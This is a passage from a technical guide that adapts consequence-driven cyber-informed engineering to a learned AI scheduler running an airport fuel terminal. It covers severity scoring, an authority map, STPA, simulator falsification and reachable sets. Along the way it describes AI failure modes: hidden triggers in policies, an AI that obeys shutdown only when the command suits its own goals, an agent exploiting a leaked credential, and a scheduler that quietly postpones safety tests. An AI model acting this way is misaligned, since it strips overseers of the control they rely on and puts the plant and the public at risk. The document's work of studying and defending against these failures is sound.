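Accident records are the next source. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which a power interruption knocked out the control system of a power plant during commissioning. The plant tripped, but neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency pump started. The steam turbine lost all its lubricating oil while it was still slowing down, which wrecked its bearings, rotor, seals and blading. Repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost another $30 million in income. No attacker was involved, but a CCE team can use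 the record as evidence that the plant can get into this state, and someone or something might put it there again.

The team needs to imagine attacks only after this. Freeman and colleagues suggest looking for chokepoints, such as the pipeline that feeds a gas-fired power station, and for automatic systems that an attacker could mislead with false data. The terminal's import pipe is an obvious chokepoint.

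### Events that a break-in analysis tends to miss

People usually imagine an attack as an intruder doing something. Four prompts beyond those in the laboratory's guide help with a controller that already runs the plant.

The controller can also cause harm by doing nothing. A scheduler that sends no commands eventually leaves the airport without fuel, whereas an intruder who sends none is harmless. The scheduler could also fail to act halfway through a job, for example by opening an inlet and starting the pump, both normal commands, and then never stopping the pump.

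A list of events can miss slow damage, which happens at no particular moment, so the team can also ask which safety margins the controller could wear away. The stock can shrink this way, and so can the strength of the pipe. A scheduler that shuts valves a little too fast could send small surges along the pipe, each within its pressure rating, until a weld cracks from fatigue. The crew's skill is also a margin. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a laboratory white paper on electricity networks, warn that people may lose the ability to do the tasks that AI takes over, which becomes a danger when the AI is unavailable or makes a risky decision that nobody recognises. For each margin, the team can ask how far it could shrink before anyone was required to check it.

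Some commands are safe on their own but harmful together. Running a pump is normal and so is closing a valve, but a pump that runs for long against a closed valve can overheat. The turbine would have survived the loss of its control system if either oil pump had started. Wright and colleagues report that hazard studies often discard scenarios that need several independent events, because the combined probability is low. These studies also tend to discard scenarios in which a very dependable safeguard fails. That reasoning is sound for chance failures, but not when one scheduler could cause several of the events.

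Every site might have the same fault, a situation Freeman and colleagues call the horizontal application of technology. Their examples are a utility that buys all its remote control units from one vendor, so that repairs after an attack might be more than its workforce could manage, and a worm that spreads from one smart meter to the next and disconnects customers. Unlike a worm, a shared policy doesn't need to spread because it is already in place at every site, and a single update can change all the copies at once. If snow closes several airports on the same day, several terminals face the same unfamiliar condition at once. Stewart and colleagues mention a similar risk on the grid, where AI controllers that all respond at once could destabilise frequency or voltage.

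### Screening, and the danger of doing it early

In the laboratory's version, the team now strikes out every event that nobody could cause by cyber means. For a learned controller, the team instead strikes out every event that this controller could not cause through its own authority. Both tests exclude lightning and a road tanker crash. The second also excludes some events that an intruder could cause, such as a false fire alarm from a system with no link to the scheduler. Those events belong in a separate CCE study with a human adversary.

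The team does not yet know what the controller's authority is, because it traces the controller's connections only in the next phase. Until then, people answer from memory or from drawings. An engineer might strike out "fire pump fails to start" because the scheduler has no connection to the fire pump. But if the fire pump and the transfer pumps share an electrical supply, the scheduler might be able to trip that supply by starting every transfer pump at once. The team would do better to allow three answers (yes, no with a written reason, and unknown) and to keep every unknown on the list until someone has traced the connection.

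A team can also wrongly screen out an event because a safeguard seems to prevent it. If the team accepts an engineer's reasonable claim that the scheduler cannot overfill a tank, since a float switch would cut the pump's power, the overfill disappears from the list and nobody checks whether the switch still works. Wright and colleagues recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach, and using ordinary failure probabilities only for the others. The float switch has no software, so it deserves some credit, but the team should award it later, after estimating how often the switch fails.

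When a list is too long to score in full, Freeman and colleagues suggest shortening it with only the first three criteria (area, duration and breadth). None of these measures injury, so an explosion that killed two workers without interrupting supply could be among the first events removed. A plant that handles fuel should also use the safety criterion when shortening its list.

### The scoring formula

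The team scores each remaining event on six criteria, with 0 for no significant effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

points = 3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost

An event that scores 5 on every criterion gets 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 70 points. An event's severity score is its points as a percentage of 70. The laboratory's electricity experts chose these weights as an example, and each organisation should set its own, normally from 1 to 3.

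The thresholds also need adapting. In the laboratory's example, the area score reaches medium when a utility cannot supply more than 300 megawatts of its firm load, a measure that does not apply to a fuel terminal. The version below keeps the meaning of each criterion. For duration, it also keeps the laboratory's thresholds for how long customers are without power.

| Criterion | Weight | Low (1) | Medium (3) | High (5) |
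|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3 | Deliveries run late | The airport rations fuel | The airport has no fuel |
| Duration | 3 | Less than 1 day | 1 to 5 days | 5 days or more |
| Breadth | 3 | One site | Several sites, and recovery needs outside help | Most sites, and nobody knows how long recovery will take |
| System integrity | 2 | The owner can restore the system and trust it | The owner knows how to restore it but lacks the means to regain confidence | The owner can restore it but cannot trust it |
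| Safety | 2 | Some risk inside the fence | Definite risk outside the fence | Possible loss of life |
| Cost | 1 | Significant but affordable | Takes years to recover from | Threatens bankruptcy |

Freeman and colleagues score the turbine accident as an example. Area scores 1 because the utility could supply its customers by other means. Duration scores 5 because the team believed recovery took more than a month. Breadth scores 3 because several systems could have been affected and the same thing might happen at the utility's other plants. Integrity also scores 3 because, until an investigation was complete, managers would have to assume that someone had compromised the system. Safety scores 1 for the risk to staff on site, and cost scores 3 for the $42 million loss. The weighted total is 3 + 15 + 9 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 38 points out of 70, or 54%.

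The integrity score applies even though nobody had attacked the plant, because owners who cannot explain a failure have to treat it as possible sabotage for a while. After an accident with a learned controller, this could last a long time, because investigators may never find out why the policy sent the command it did.

### The terminal's scores

| Event | Area | Duration | Breadth | Integrity | Safety | Cost | Points | Severity |
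|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overfill | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 46 | 66% |
| Surge rupture | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 36 | 51% |
| Supply stop | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 40% |
| Surge rupture with one day's stock | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 42 | 60% |
| Tank overfill, one policy at every terminal | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 62 | 89% |

The overfill gets 5 for safety because a tank fire could kill people, and 5 for duration because the site would probably stay shut for more than five days. The other two tanks may survive, so the airport could ration its fuel instead of running out. A surge rupture would put the import pipe out of use for a few days while the airport rations what is in the tanks. The pipe runs beyond the terminal's fence, so the leak would endanger the public.

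The supply stop leaves the airport with no fuel, but an operator who takes over can restart the import and catch up within hours. The stop's safety score is 0 because the laboratory's criterion counts only direct harm, not harm that follows from a long outage.

The fourth row combines two of these events. Neither is the worst on the list, but if the stock is down to one day when the pipe bursts, the airport has no fuel for most of the repair. This raises the area score from 3 to 5 and the rupture's overall score from 51% to 60%, an increase that a team would miss if it scored only single events.

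The last row covers the case where one policy runs all the company's terminals and nobody can trust it after the accident. Breadth rises from 1 to 5, which adds 12 points, and integrity from 3 to 5, which adds 4. The other events would gain the same 16 points, taking the rupture to 74% and the supply stop to 63%. The order would stay the same, but all three events would be severe. If several airports ran short at once, the area score would arguably rise too, taking the overfill to 68 points, or 97%.

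Breadth rises even if no accident happens at the other sites, because a company that stops trusting a policy has to take it out of service everywhere. The company may not have enough experienced operators to run every terminal by hand.

### How far the scores depend on judgement

The overfill scores 10 points higher than the rupture only because of a guess about how the tank fire would go. Suppose the fire brigade puts the fire out quickly, the site reopens in four days, and nobody was close enough for a death to be likely. The overfill's duration and safety scores each drop from 5 to 3, and its total falls from 46 points to 36, the same as the rupture's.

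The formula also treats labels as quantities. "Medium" and "high" are in the right order, but nobody has measured whether the step between them is the same size for injuries as for outages. With the example weights, safety can add at most 10 points and duration 15. An event that killed several people and had no other effect would score 14%, while a long outage with no other effect would score 21%. A fuel company would probably want to raise the weight for safety to 3, which brings the maximum total to 75. The overfill would then score 68%, the rupture 52% and the supply stop 37%. The order is the same, and the scores change less than one might expect because most of the overfill's points come from other criteria.

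Missing information can affect a score more than the choice of weights does. Freeman and colleagues allow a team to drop a criterion it cannot score and divide by a smaller maximum. They warn that this makes the score less valid, but their turbine example makes the effect look smaller than it can be. They show that leaving out breadth, integrity or cost barely changes the result, which stays at 53% or 54%, but the turbine had middling scores on those criteria. Without duration it would have scored 23 out of 55, or 42%, and without area 35 out of 55, or 64%.

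Team members will also disagree. The laboratory advises discussing the outliers, then combining the scores by a median, an average or some other method, taking care not to push an event up or down. With a learned controller, the most likely disagreement is over integrity. The people who trained the policy may feel that retraining would restore confidence, and the operators may not. The team should write down both views, because a median of 3 would hide the disagreement. If all the scores come out too close together, the team can also redefine the criteria. This is sensible, but it lets people adjust the formula until it gives the result they want, so the record should show what they changed and why.

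These problems become more serious if the team uses a cut-off. Freeman and colleagues allow a team to drop events that score below a threshold set in advance. With a threshold of 50%, the rupture stays on the terminal's list by one point and the supply stop is dropped. But the supply stop is the only one of the three events that leaves the airport with no fuel, and supplying the airport is the terminal's critical function. It would be odd for a method built around critical functions to discard it. The scores work well for deciding which event to study first, but a low score alone should not be enough reason to drop an event.

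### How the laboratory rates AI systems

Idaho National Laboratory has published two works for electricity companies on rating the consequences of AI. A team doing CCE with the controller as the adversary would naturally look to them for help, though neither was designed for that analysis.

Stewart and colleagues describe an AI system by its availability, accuracy and speed, and judge the harm from a failure on nine criteria, including safety, cost, privacy and the length and size of an outage. They then consider what ten kinds of attack on machine learning could do to each of eleven uses of AI on the grid. The list of attacks comes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Each use is rated by colour. Predictive maintenance is green, the lowest rating, and autonomous grid control is red, the highest, because false readings could make it split the grid unnecessarily.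 Stewart and colleagues stress that a use they rate as moderate could be high in another system. Some of the detailed entries also seem to be in the wrong row (the one for cybersecurity describes spoofed thermostat readings), so a team should check them before reusing them.

They also rate the consequences of doing without AI, which CCE does not do. They rate these as moderate for autonomous grid control, because operators may make slower or worse decisions as the grid becomes more complex, and high for fault detection. A team considering removing its controller should do the same.

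*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a procedure that a utility can follow by itself. It sorts 25 uses of AI into four levels by what happens if the system fails, gives wrong outputs or slows down. Predictive maintenance is at the lowest level because engineers review its advice and periodic inspections continue anyway. That rating assumes the reviews and inspections keep happening, so a team should check that they do before relying on it. The two uses at the highest level are forms of autonomous control, which the workbook lists as "future state", meaning there are no significant deployments yet. That may be right for the grid, but learned controllers already drive valves in gas and chemical plants.

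For a particular project, the utility scores nine categories from 0 to 5 and adds the scores without weights. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. This suits an office system better than a plant. An event that scores 5 for safety, outage duration and equipment damage, and 0 for everything else, totals 15 and counts as low risk. Two of the categories concern private and operational data, so a purely physical event can score at most 35 and needs 31 to count as high. The terminal's overfill would carry over scores of 3 for service, 5 for duration, 5 for safety and 3 for cost, a total of 16. It would be high risk only if equipment damage, reliability and reputation also scored 5 each.

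The workbook also has no criterion for breadth, so running the same policy at every terminal would add almost nothing to its total, although it adds 16 points in CCE. The workbook's nine categories omit two considerations that Stewart and colleagues had included, the owner's ability to reason about the system and whether equipment could still be trusted.

Both works treat the model as a possible source of harm, to a limited extent. Stewart and colleagues cover drift, where a model gets worse as conditions change, and poor policies that break the grid's limits. In one of their examples, operators give feedback meant to calm brief disturbances, which gradually trains a controller to abandon its more robust settings. The workbook's security checklist includes hidden triggers and "excessive agency", which means making decisions beyond the intended scope. The workbook's online version, Idaho National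 Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, also uses nine categories and gives data poisoning, model theft and adversarial attacks as examples of AI-specific threats.

None of the three covers a controller that does exactly what it was trained to do and causes harm because the training rewarded the wrong thing. The workbook's failure modes are an unavailable system, a wrong output and a slow response. A scheduler could run without interruption, forecast the airport's demand correctly and answer in a second, and still let the tanks run down to save energy, so a utility that filled in the worksheet honestly might find nothing to report. A team can still use the workbook's questions about who may override the system and how quickly anyone would notice a failure, but it should take its event list from hazard studies, accident records and the four prompts above.

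## Tracing what the controller can command, and how commands lead to harm

In the second and third phases, CCE teams work out how the ranked events could happen by tracing how the plant's parts connect and then writing attack scenarios. Much of the laboratory's guidance on these phases is about routes into the plant. The terminal's scheduler does not need a route in, so the team can spend most of its time on what the scheduler's commands can change, including things several steps away from any valve.

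### The authority map

In ordinary CCE, the team starts from the component that would have to misbehave and works backwards. With a controller, it should also work forwards from each of the controller's outputs. Working backwards from the import pump leads to the motor starter, the float switch and the scheduler, while working forwards from the scheduler might lead to a maintenance calendar that nobody had connected with the pump. If something turns up in only one direction, the team has probably missed a link.

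The result is an authority map, which lists everything the controller can command. It is adapted from the laboratory's system description and has four kinds of entry.

| Kind of entry | What the terminal's scheduler can change | Events affected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writes | Tank inlet valves, tank outlet valves, import pump, emergency valve | All three |
| Modes, limits and configuration | Which tank counts as "receiving"; the level at which the operators' high-level alarm sounds | Overfill |
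| Effects through other automation | Float switches, which cut the pump's power if a tank gets too full; the supplier's depot, which sends fuel on request; an electrical supply shared by several pumps | Overfill, supply stop |
| Effects through people | The daily plan that operators follow; the priority of its alarm messages; the dates when a tank is free for maintenance | All three |

Configuration entries are easy to underrate because changing a setting has no immediate physical effect. Freeman and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack, proposed by the researcher Reid Wightman, on variable frequency drives, which control the speed of electric motors. A setting called the skip frequency keeps the motor away from speeds at which it would vibrate dangerously. Wightman noted that this setting was writable in many cases. If the terminal's pump has a drive like this, engineers who let the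 scheduler set the pump's speed may also have let it change the skip frequency that protects the motor.

A network diagram will not show everything the controller can affect. At the terminal, the shared supply that the scheduler could trip appears only on the electrical drawings. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* calls for engineers to document mechanical and electrical components as well as programmable and networked ones.

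The maintenance dates are probably the easiest entry to miss. The float switches need proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden failures. Suppose the tank must be out of service for the test, so the maintenance staff ask the scheduler for a free day. With one tank out, the terminal has 10,000 m³ of storage instead of 15,000 and less room to move pumping to cheap hours. The scheduler's reward covers energy and waiting time but has no term for an overdue test, so training could easily produce a policy that keeps offering a later date. If the switch fails in the meantime, nobody finds out. The scheduler would then have weakened the only overfill protection that contains no software, without ever sending the switch a command.

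Freeman and colleagues use the phrase "unverified trust" for places where an organisation relies on something without checking it. The maintenance calendar is a good example, because staff treat the scheduler's dates as facts about the plant. To find similar cases, the team can ask who or what reads each scheduler output, and what that reader would do if the output were wrong.

The team should check the map by experiment as well as against documents. If an engineer believes that the scheduler can only read the alarm settings, for example, someone should try to change them from the scheduler's account on an offline copy of the system. Some entries, such as the supplier's depot, will stay uncertain because the team cannot inspect them.

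A language-model agent's reach is harder to map because the agent can write code and look for new routes. The map should include anything the agent could reach with passwords or files it might come across, as the leaked credential in the Anthropic incidents showed. If the team cannot list these, it should assume the agent can reach everything on the same network.

### What remains of an attack scenario

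The laboratory's third phase assumes an intruder who, according to Freeman and colleagues, must develop a payload (the code or commands that do the damage), gain access to the control system, and get the payload to the right devices. With a learned controller, all three tasks are complete before the analysis begins, because the policy is the payload and the plant's own engineers installed it. The access part of each scenario can therefore be a reference to one entry in the authority map.

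Tampering is the exception, because someone who wants to alter the policy still needs a way in. The ordinary access analysis therefore applies to the supplier and the update process. Freeman and colleagues mention the Havex campaign of 2014, in which attackers altered update packages for industrial control equipment and so reached machines with no internet connection. If one policy update goes to all the company's terminals, the attacker only has to interfere in one place.

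Actions matter as much as before, but they now look like ordinary commands. In the surge rupture, the controller closes the emergency valve while fuel is moving at full flow. A defender needs to know which valve it is, how fast it closes and what the flow is. The analysis doesn't need network addresses or message formats, and leaving them out makes the file less useful to a thief.

Timing still covers the order of the steps and how quickly they follow one another. An intruder may choose a quiet hour to avoid being seen, but the scheduler runs through every quiet hour anyway, so the team should assume that the sequence starts when the fewest people are on shift.

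Triggering changes most, because the trigger is now a set of plant states in which the policy behaves differently, rather than a date or a "go" signal from the attacker. The team can look for such states by feeding made-up readings to an offline copy of the policy. Suppose the scheduler reads the three tank levels, the hour and the airport's rate of withdrawal. Checking each level in steps of 10 cm gives 100 values per tank, or a million combinations. Including 24 hours and ten rates of withdrawal raises the total to 240 million, which a computer that evaluates the policy 10,000 times a second would finish in under seven hours.

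Checking the policy's commands on a grid of tank levels takes little enough compute to be worth doing, but it can miss things. If someone has planted a trigger that covers only 5 cm of the level in each of three tanks, a grid with 10 cm steps has a one in eight chance of landing inside it. If the policy also remembers earlier readings, the team would have to check sequences of readings, and there are far too many to check.

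The target details in this analysis mostly describe the machinery, such as how fast a valve closes and how much pressure a pump can produce. An intruder would instead need to know the software version of each device. The team should still record which version of the policy it examined, because a new version has the same command authority but may have different triggers.

Critical needs are much less useful when the scheduler is the adversary. In ordinary CCE, an intruder has to acquire drawings, software or a sample of the equipment, and a company that notices someone collecting these is warned of a possible attack. Freeman and colleagues describe a Ukrainian power company that detected an intruder on its corporate network months before the attacks of December 2015 and took corrective action. The company failed to remove the intruder's access, but the trouble it caused the intruder may have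 spared it from the attacks. The scheduler does not need to steal or buy anything, so the terminal should not expect this kind of warning.

The company can still catch a few warning signs by logging every change to the scheduler's permissions, every update to the policy, and every postponed proof test. A language-model agent may also have to look up a manual or ask for a password, which would appear in the logs.

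The choke points are also in different places when the adversary is the scheduler. An intruder's routes often converge in the network, at a gateway or a shared server, but the scheduler is already past those. Its commands converge at the interface where it hands them to the rest of the plant, and again at the actuators. Its effects through people bypass that interface, so they need their own choke points, such as the person who approves maintenance dates.

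### Checks at the command interface

In *APEXA* (2026), a language model operates motors at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source for experiments. Five fixed checks run in the server that sends the motor commands, outside the model and its instructions. The checks cover limit switches, permitted positions, moves of more than half the motor's range, speed, and how long a continuous movement may last. The tests used a simulated motor controller and 50 scenarios of eight kinds, including contradictory commands and instructions to ignore all limits. The correct response in every scenario is to refuse.

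*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several ways of checking a command before it takes effect. Language-model agents dealt with faults in a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. They could, for example, start a standby pump or reduce the feed, but could not bypass the plant's 11 automatic safety functions. When no agent intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With three of the four models, it stopped in five to eight when the agents' actions were checked.

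The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave the most useful result for a CCE team. Its agents had 13 stops without a check, seven when fixed rules determined which actions were admissible, and 15 when a language model judged each action. This is one small model on one simulated plant, but it suggests that a reviewer at the choke point can make matters worse. Vyas and Mercangöz also looked for a single permitted action that would have rescued each case. They found none in four scenarios where the column's condenser lost cooling, so no check could have helped in those.

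The APEXA checks and the fixed rules in OperAItor are all software, and like any limit on commands, they cannot issue a needed command that the controller fails to send.

### Generating scenarios with STPA

STPA, the hazard study that starts from a system's commands, is a more systematic way to find scenarios than brainstorming. Its four steps are to define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out why each might occur. At the terminal, the event list covers most of the first step and the authority map covers most of the second.

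*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook, which defines unsafe control actions as those that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it too early, too late or out of order, or keep it going too long or stop it too soon.

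| How the command is unsafe | Tank overfill | Surge rupture | Supply stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The scheduler never closes the inlet of a full tank | It does not slow the pump before closing a valve | It orders no import while the stock falls |
| Wrongly given | It opens the inlet of a tank that is already full | It uses the emergency valve for an ordinary stop | It fills a tank up to its float switch, which cuts the pump's power |
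| Mistimed or out of order | It changes to the next tank an hour late, by which time the level is 2 m higher | It closes the inlet valve first and stops the pump afterwards | It starts the import only after the tanks have run dry |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | It pumps for three hours into a tank with room for two | It cuts short the pump's slow-down and closes the valve while the flow is still high | It stops each day's import half an hour early |

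Most of these commands are normal at some point during the terminal's operations. Only opening the inlet of a full tank is plainly wrong, and even that would look normal if the level gauge were reading low. A rule that blocks forbidden commands would therefore catch few of the cases in the table.

The team should ask the same four questions about every entry in the authority map, for each event. The terminal's map has 12 entries, so three events require 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 questions. The team can dismiss most of them in a few seconds. Applying "not given" to maintenance dates leads to the postponed proof test, which a team that looked only at valves and pumps would have missed.

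The fourth step is harder with a learned policy because nobody can read off why it sent a command. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, test the policy instead of inspecting its logic. They divide the task into phases and examine each one separately. In their example, a reinforcement-learning policy flies a delivery drone through a forest, and the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They disturb the policy in each phase with sensor noise, delayed actuators, and winds of up to 40 miles an hour, and look for what the unsafe runs have in common. At the terminal, the phases could be importing fuel, changing from one tank to another, and supplying the airport. Changing tanks is brief, so it would contribute little to an average score, but it is when an overfill or a surge is most likely to begin.

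Senczyszyn and colleagues feed the hazards they find back into training, for example by adding a penalty to the reward. This should improve the policy, but it makes safety harder to assess later, because doing well on disturbances the policy trained on shows less about how it would handle others. The team should therefore keep some scenarios out of training. Senczyszyn and colleagues also say that their method gives no formal guarantee for an arbitrary neural policy.

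Analysts can apply STPA to the developers too. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) does this for an artificial pancreas, a device whose learned policy decides how much insulin to give. The unsafe control actions it identifies are design decisions, such as how developers specify the reward and build the training environment. Each leads to one of two hazards, a recommended dose that is too large or too small. For the terminal, the "not given" category would include developers leaving a penalty for low stocks out of the reward.

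### Using STPA on loss of control over AI

Since 2025, safety researchers have also used STPA to study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) tabulates ways this could happen. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) In the paper's basic model, a person is the controller and the AI is part of the process that the person controls. In one example, a shutdown command fails because the AI has its own goals and complies only when the command does not interfere with them.

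Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to deal with, since an AI can act much faster than the person overseeing it. They demonstrate the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They explicitly exclude systems with an automated AI controller, which the terminal has, but their table still fits one part of the terminal, the loop in which an operator watches the scheduler and can take over.

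Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company, using public documents. One unsafe control action they found is shutting the agent down after it has done the harm. This can happen even when every part works, for example if the warning waits in a queue or the person who sees it needs someone else's approval.

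The terminal has little spare capacity for delays like these. Carlucci and colleagues mention a 30-minute monitoring delay as one of the figures that need checking against how fast an agent acts. Suppose a tank's float switch has failed and operators take control 30 minutes after the fuel reaches the switch. By then another 500 m³ has come in, but the tank had room for only 250 m³, so the other 250 m³ has spilled.

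Carlucci and colleagues reviewed published safety frameworks and found gaps in who is responsible for what. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting an AI system, had no named person or team to carry them out. One role had the authority to widen the agent's deployment, but none had the authority to narrow it. They note that companies may have such people without disclosing it. A CCE team can check the authority map for the same gaps, since plants often have a procedure for adding permissions but none for removing them.

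They also used a method for finding how safeguards wear down even when everyone does their job reasonably well. Staff remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, exceptions pile up, and reviewers have more to check in the same time. A new version of the AI can also go into use while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Another of their patterns applies to the terminal's daily plan. If the agent explains its work, a reviewer tends to check the work against the explanation instead of the facts. The method assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards, so it suits a faulty scheduler better than a malicious one.

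Neither paper tests its predictions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have identified different hazards. That seems acceptable for a method meant to produce questions, but it means a team cannot assume that a finished STPA table lists every hazard.

### Searching for bad command sequences in a simulator

People are poor at imagining long sequences of commands, so engineers can use a computer to try thousands of them. The usual technique is called falsification. An engineer writes down a rule that the plant should never break, and a program searches in a simulator for command sequences that break it.

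The program needs to know when it is getting close, so it uses a number called the robustness. For a tank whose fuel must stay below the rim, this is

ρ = min over time of (height of the rim − height of the fuel).

If ρ is positive, the rule held and ρ is the smallest margin during the run. ρ becomes negative when the tank overflows, provided the simulator lets the calculated level rise past the rim. A tank with 3 m to spare has a margin of 1 m after an hour of full inflow and none after an hour and a half. The program keeps changing the commands and rerunning the simulation to look for a lower ρ.

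*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) used a language model as the search program. In one test case, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Starting at full throttle and easing off later gave a top speed of 119.6 in that time and a robustness score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout broke the limit, with a top speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2. After each attempt, the researchers gave the model the score, some of the car's speeds, and the moment when the car came closest to the limit.

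Researchers had a language model try to break 21 rules on five simulated systems and compared its results with those of specialised tools from a 2025 competition. The model ranked first or tied for first on 14 rules. On six rules, it succeeded with its first simulation in all ten runs. Much of this success came from knowing what the controls were called. When a smaller model saw only numbered inputs, it needed about 25 simulations on average to break the speed rule and failed in one run out of ten. Once the researchers told it the rule and named the inputs "throttle" and "brake", it needed 1.4. The evaluation cost around $100, which is little compared with the cost of a CCE study.

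The language model's failures are more relevant to a plant. On a steam condenser run by a neural-network controller, it found no violation in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each. Random search also found none in ten runs, although the competition allowed up to 1,500 simulations per run. FReaK, a tool that fits a simpler model to the simulator and uses it to choose what to try next, found a violation in every run, after about 45 simulations on average. A team that had used only the language model or only random search might have concluded that the controller was safe. On a rule involving a different neural-network controller, the language model succeeded at once in every run and random search never did. It makes sense to use several tools and to treat a clean result from any one of them as weak evidence of safety.

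A CCE team can use falsification in two ways. It can disconnect the policy and let the program choose the commands, to look for the worst outcome that the controller's authority allows. It can also leave the policy connected and let the program choose conditions such as tank levels and withdrawals, to look for triggers. The worst-case search in data networks used this second approach.

A team searching over conditions has to decide which ones are realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty in the same sort of search for self-driving cars, because scenarios must both expose failures and be possible in the real world. At a plant, it seems wiser to include doubtful conditions, because some that look unrealistic, such as a snowstorm that closes the airport for a day, may still happen.

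A search can also reveal milder problems. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an AI controller on a simulated power grid and found that, under one type of disturbance, it took more actions to earn the same reward. On real equipment, extra switching adds wear, which could become one of the slow forms of damage on the team's list.

### Why a clean search proves little

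Even a perfect search can only find what the simulator contains. The terminal's simulator was built to train a scheduler, so it probably concentrates on energy and waiting times. If it assumes that the float switches always work, the pump stops whenever a tank's fuel comes within 0.5 m of the rim, and no sequence of commands can cause an overfill in simulation. The search would then find no path to the event with the highest severity score, but only because of that assumption.

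A simulator can also miss the surge if its time steps are too long. With one-minute steps, a valve that closes in 5 seconds looks much the same as one that closes in 60, and the simulation produces no pressure wave for the search to find. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator normally uses six-second steps, which are reasonable for a distillation column but still too coarse for the terminal's emergency valve.

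Vyas and Mercangöz also tested a check that simulated each proposed action before allowing it. The check's simulator exactly matched the simulated plant, which let them compare the checks fairly but meant that simulator error could not affect the results. No simulator matches a real plant exactly, as the hotel simulator showed.

*BALLAST* (2026) takes a more careful approach to the same problem, using a simulated model of a water-treatment plant that forecasts what will happen next. The model learned from five days of normal running, recorded once a second, and its error margin came from the following 18 hours of normal running. The paper then checks that the forecasts stay within this margin on records of attacks, which the model had not seen in training. A terminal could run a similar check on records of past upsets, such as pump trips and failed valves. Few plants will have records of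 anything as extreme as an overfill, though, so the margin would remain untested for the events that matter most.

When a search finds a harmful sequence of commands, an engineer can check it by hand in a few minutes, and if the simulation was accurate, the team has a new scenario. If the search finds nothing, the team should keep the event on its list and record the tools it used, the number of simulations it ran, and the protections it assumed were working.

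### What TAIGR tests

Tests on real equipment avoid some of these problems. Idaho National Laboratory has a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). According to *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025), the programme began with a workshop for utilities, vendors, regulators and academics, where many vendors admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The laboratory and its industry partners then launched the AMARANTH project, with Department of Energy funding, to work on the safety and resilience concerns the industry had raised.

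TAIGR is meant to address AI systems that invent believable falsehoods, recommendations that are plausible but wrong, and attackers who manipulate the data or the model. The laboratory modelled it on an older government programme that tests industrial control equipment for security weaknesses, and participation in both is voluntary. In August 2025 the working groups still had to develop the test procedures, and Huffman reports no results.

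Most of these concerns belong under effects through people on the authority map, because the harm comes when an operator acts on bad advice. They don't obviously include a controller that works as trained but has more authority than anyone realised. A participating utility could reasonably ask the laboratory to test for this too, by finding out which commands the rest of the system accepts from the AI.

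The programme's great advantage is the laboratory's own test grid, which runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Tests on real lines and relays avoid a simulator's errors, but they run in real time. The car simulations in the falsification study each cover 50 seconds, so 1,500 of them would take about 21 hours on real equipment. If each run covered a full day, as a test of the terminal's scheduler might, 1,500 runs would take more than four years. A physical testbed is therefore too slow for finding bad sequences, but it is useful for confirming the few that a simulator has already found.

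## Testing which physical limits would still hold

A simulator search that finds no way to cause an event cannot rule the event out, so the team also has to calculate what the plant cannot do, whatever commands it receives. Many of these calculations fit on one line. They also show which of the terminal's apparent safeguards would stop the scheduler.

### The reachable set

Engineers describe a changing plant with an equation of the form

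dx/dt = f(x, u, d).

Here x is the plant's state at one moment, a list of numbers such as the three tank levels, the flow in the import pipe and the position of each valve. The commands are u, and d is everything else that acts on the plant, such as the airport's withdrawals or a pump that trips by itself. The function f comes from physics and gives the rate at which each number in x changes.

Starting from a state x₀, the reachable set over a time T is

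R(x₀, T) = { x(t) : x(0) = x₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ T, u in U, d in D }.

U is still the set of permitted command sequences, and D is the range of outside conditions the team decides to consider. If R contains a dangerous state, the event is possible within time T. Otherwise, it cannot happen in that time, whatever the policy does.

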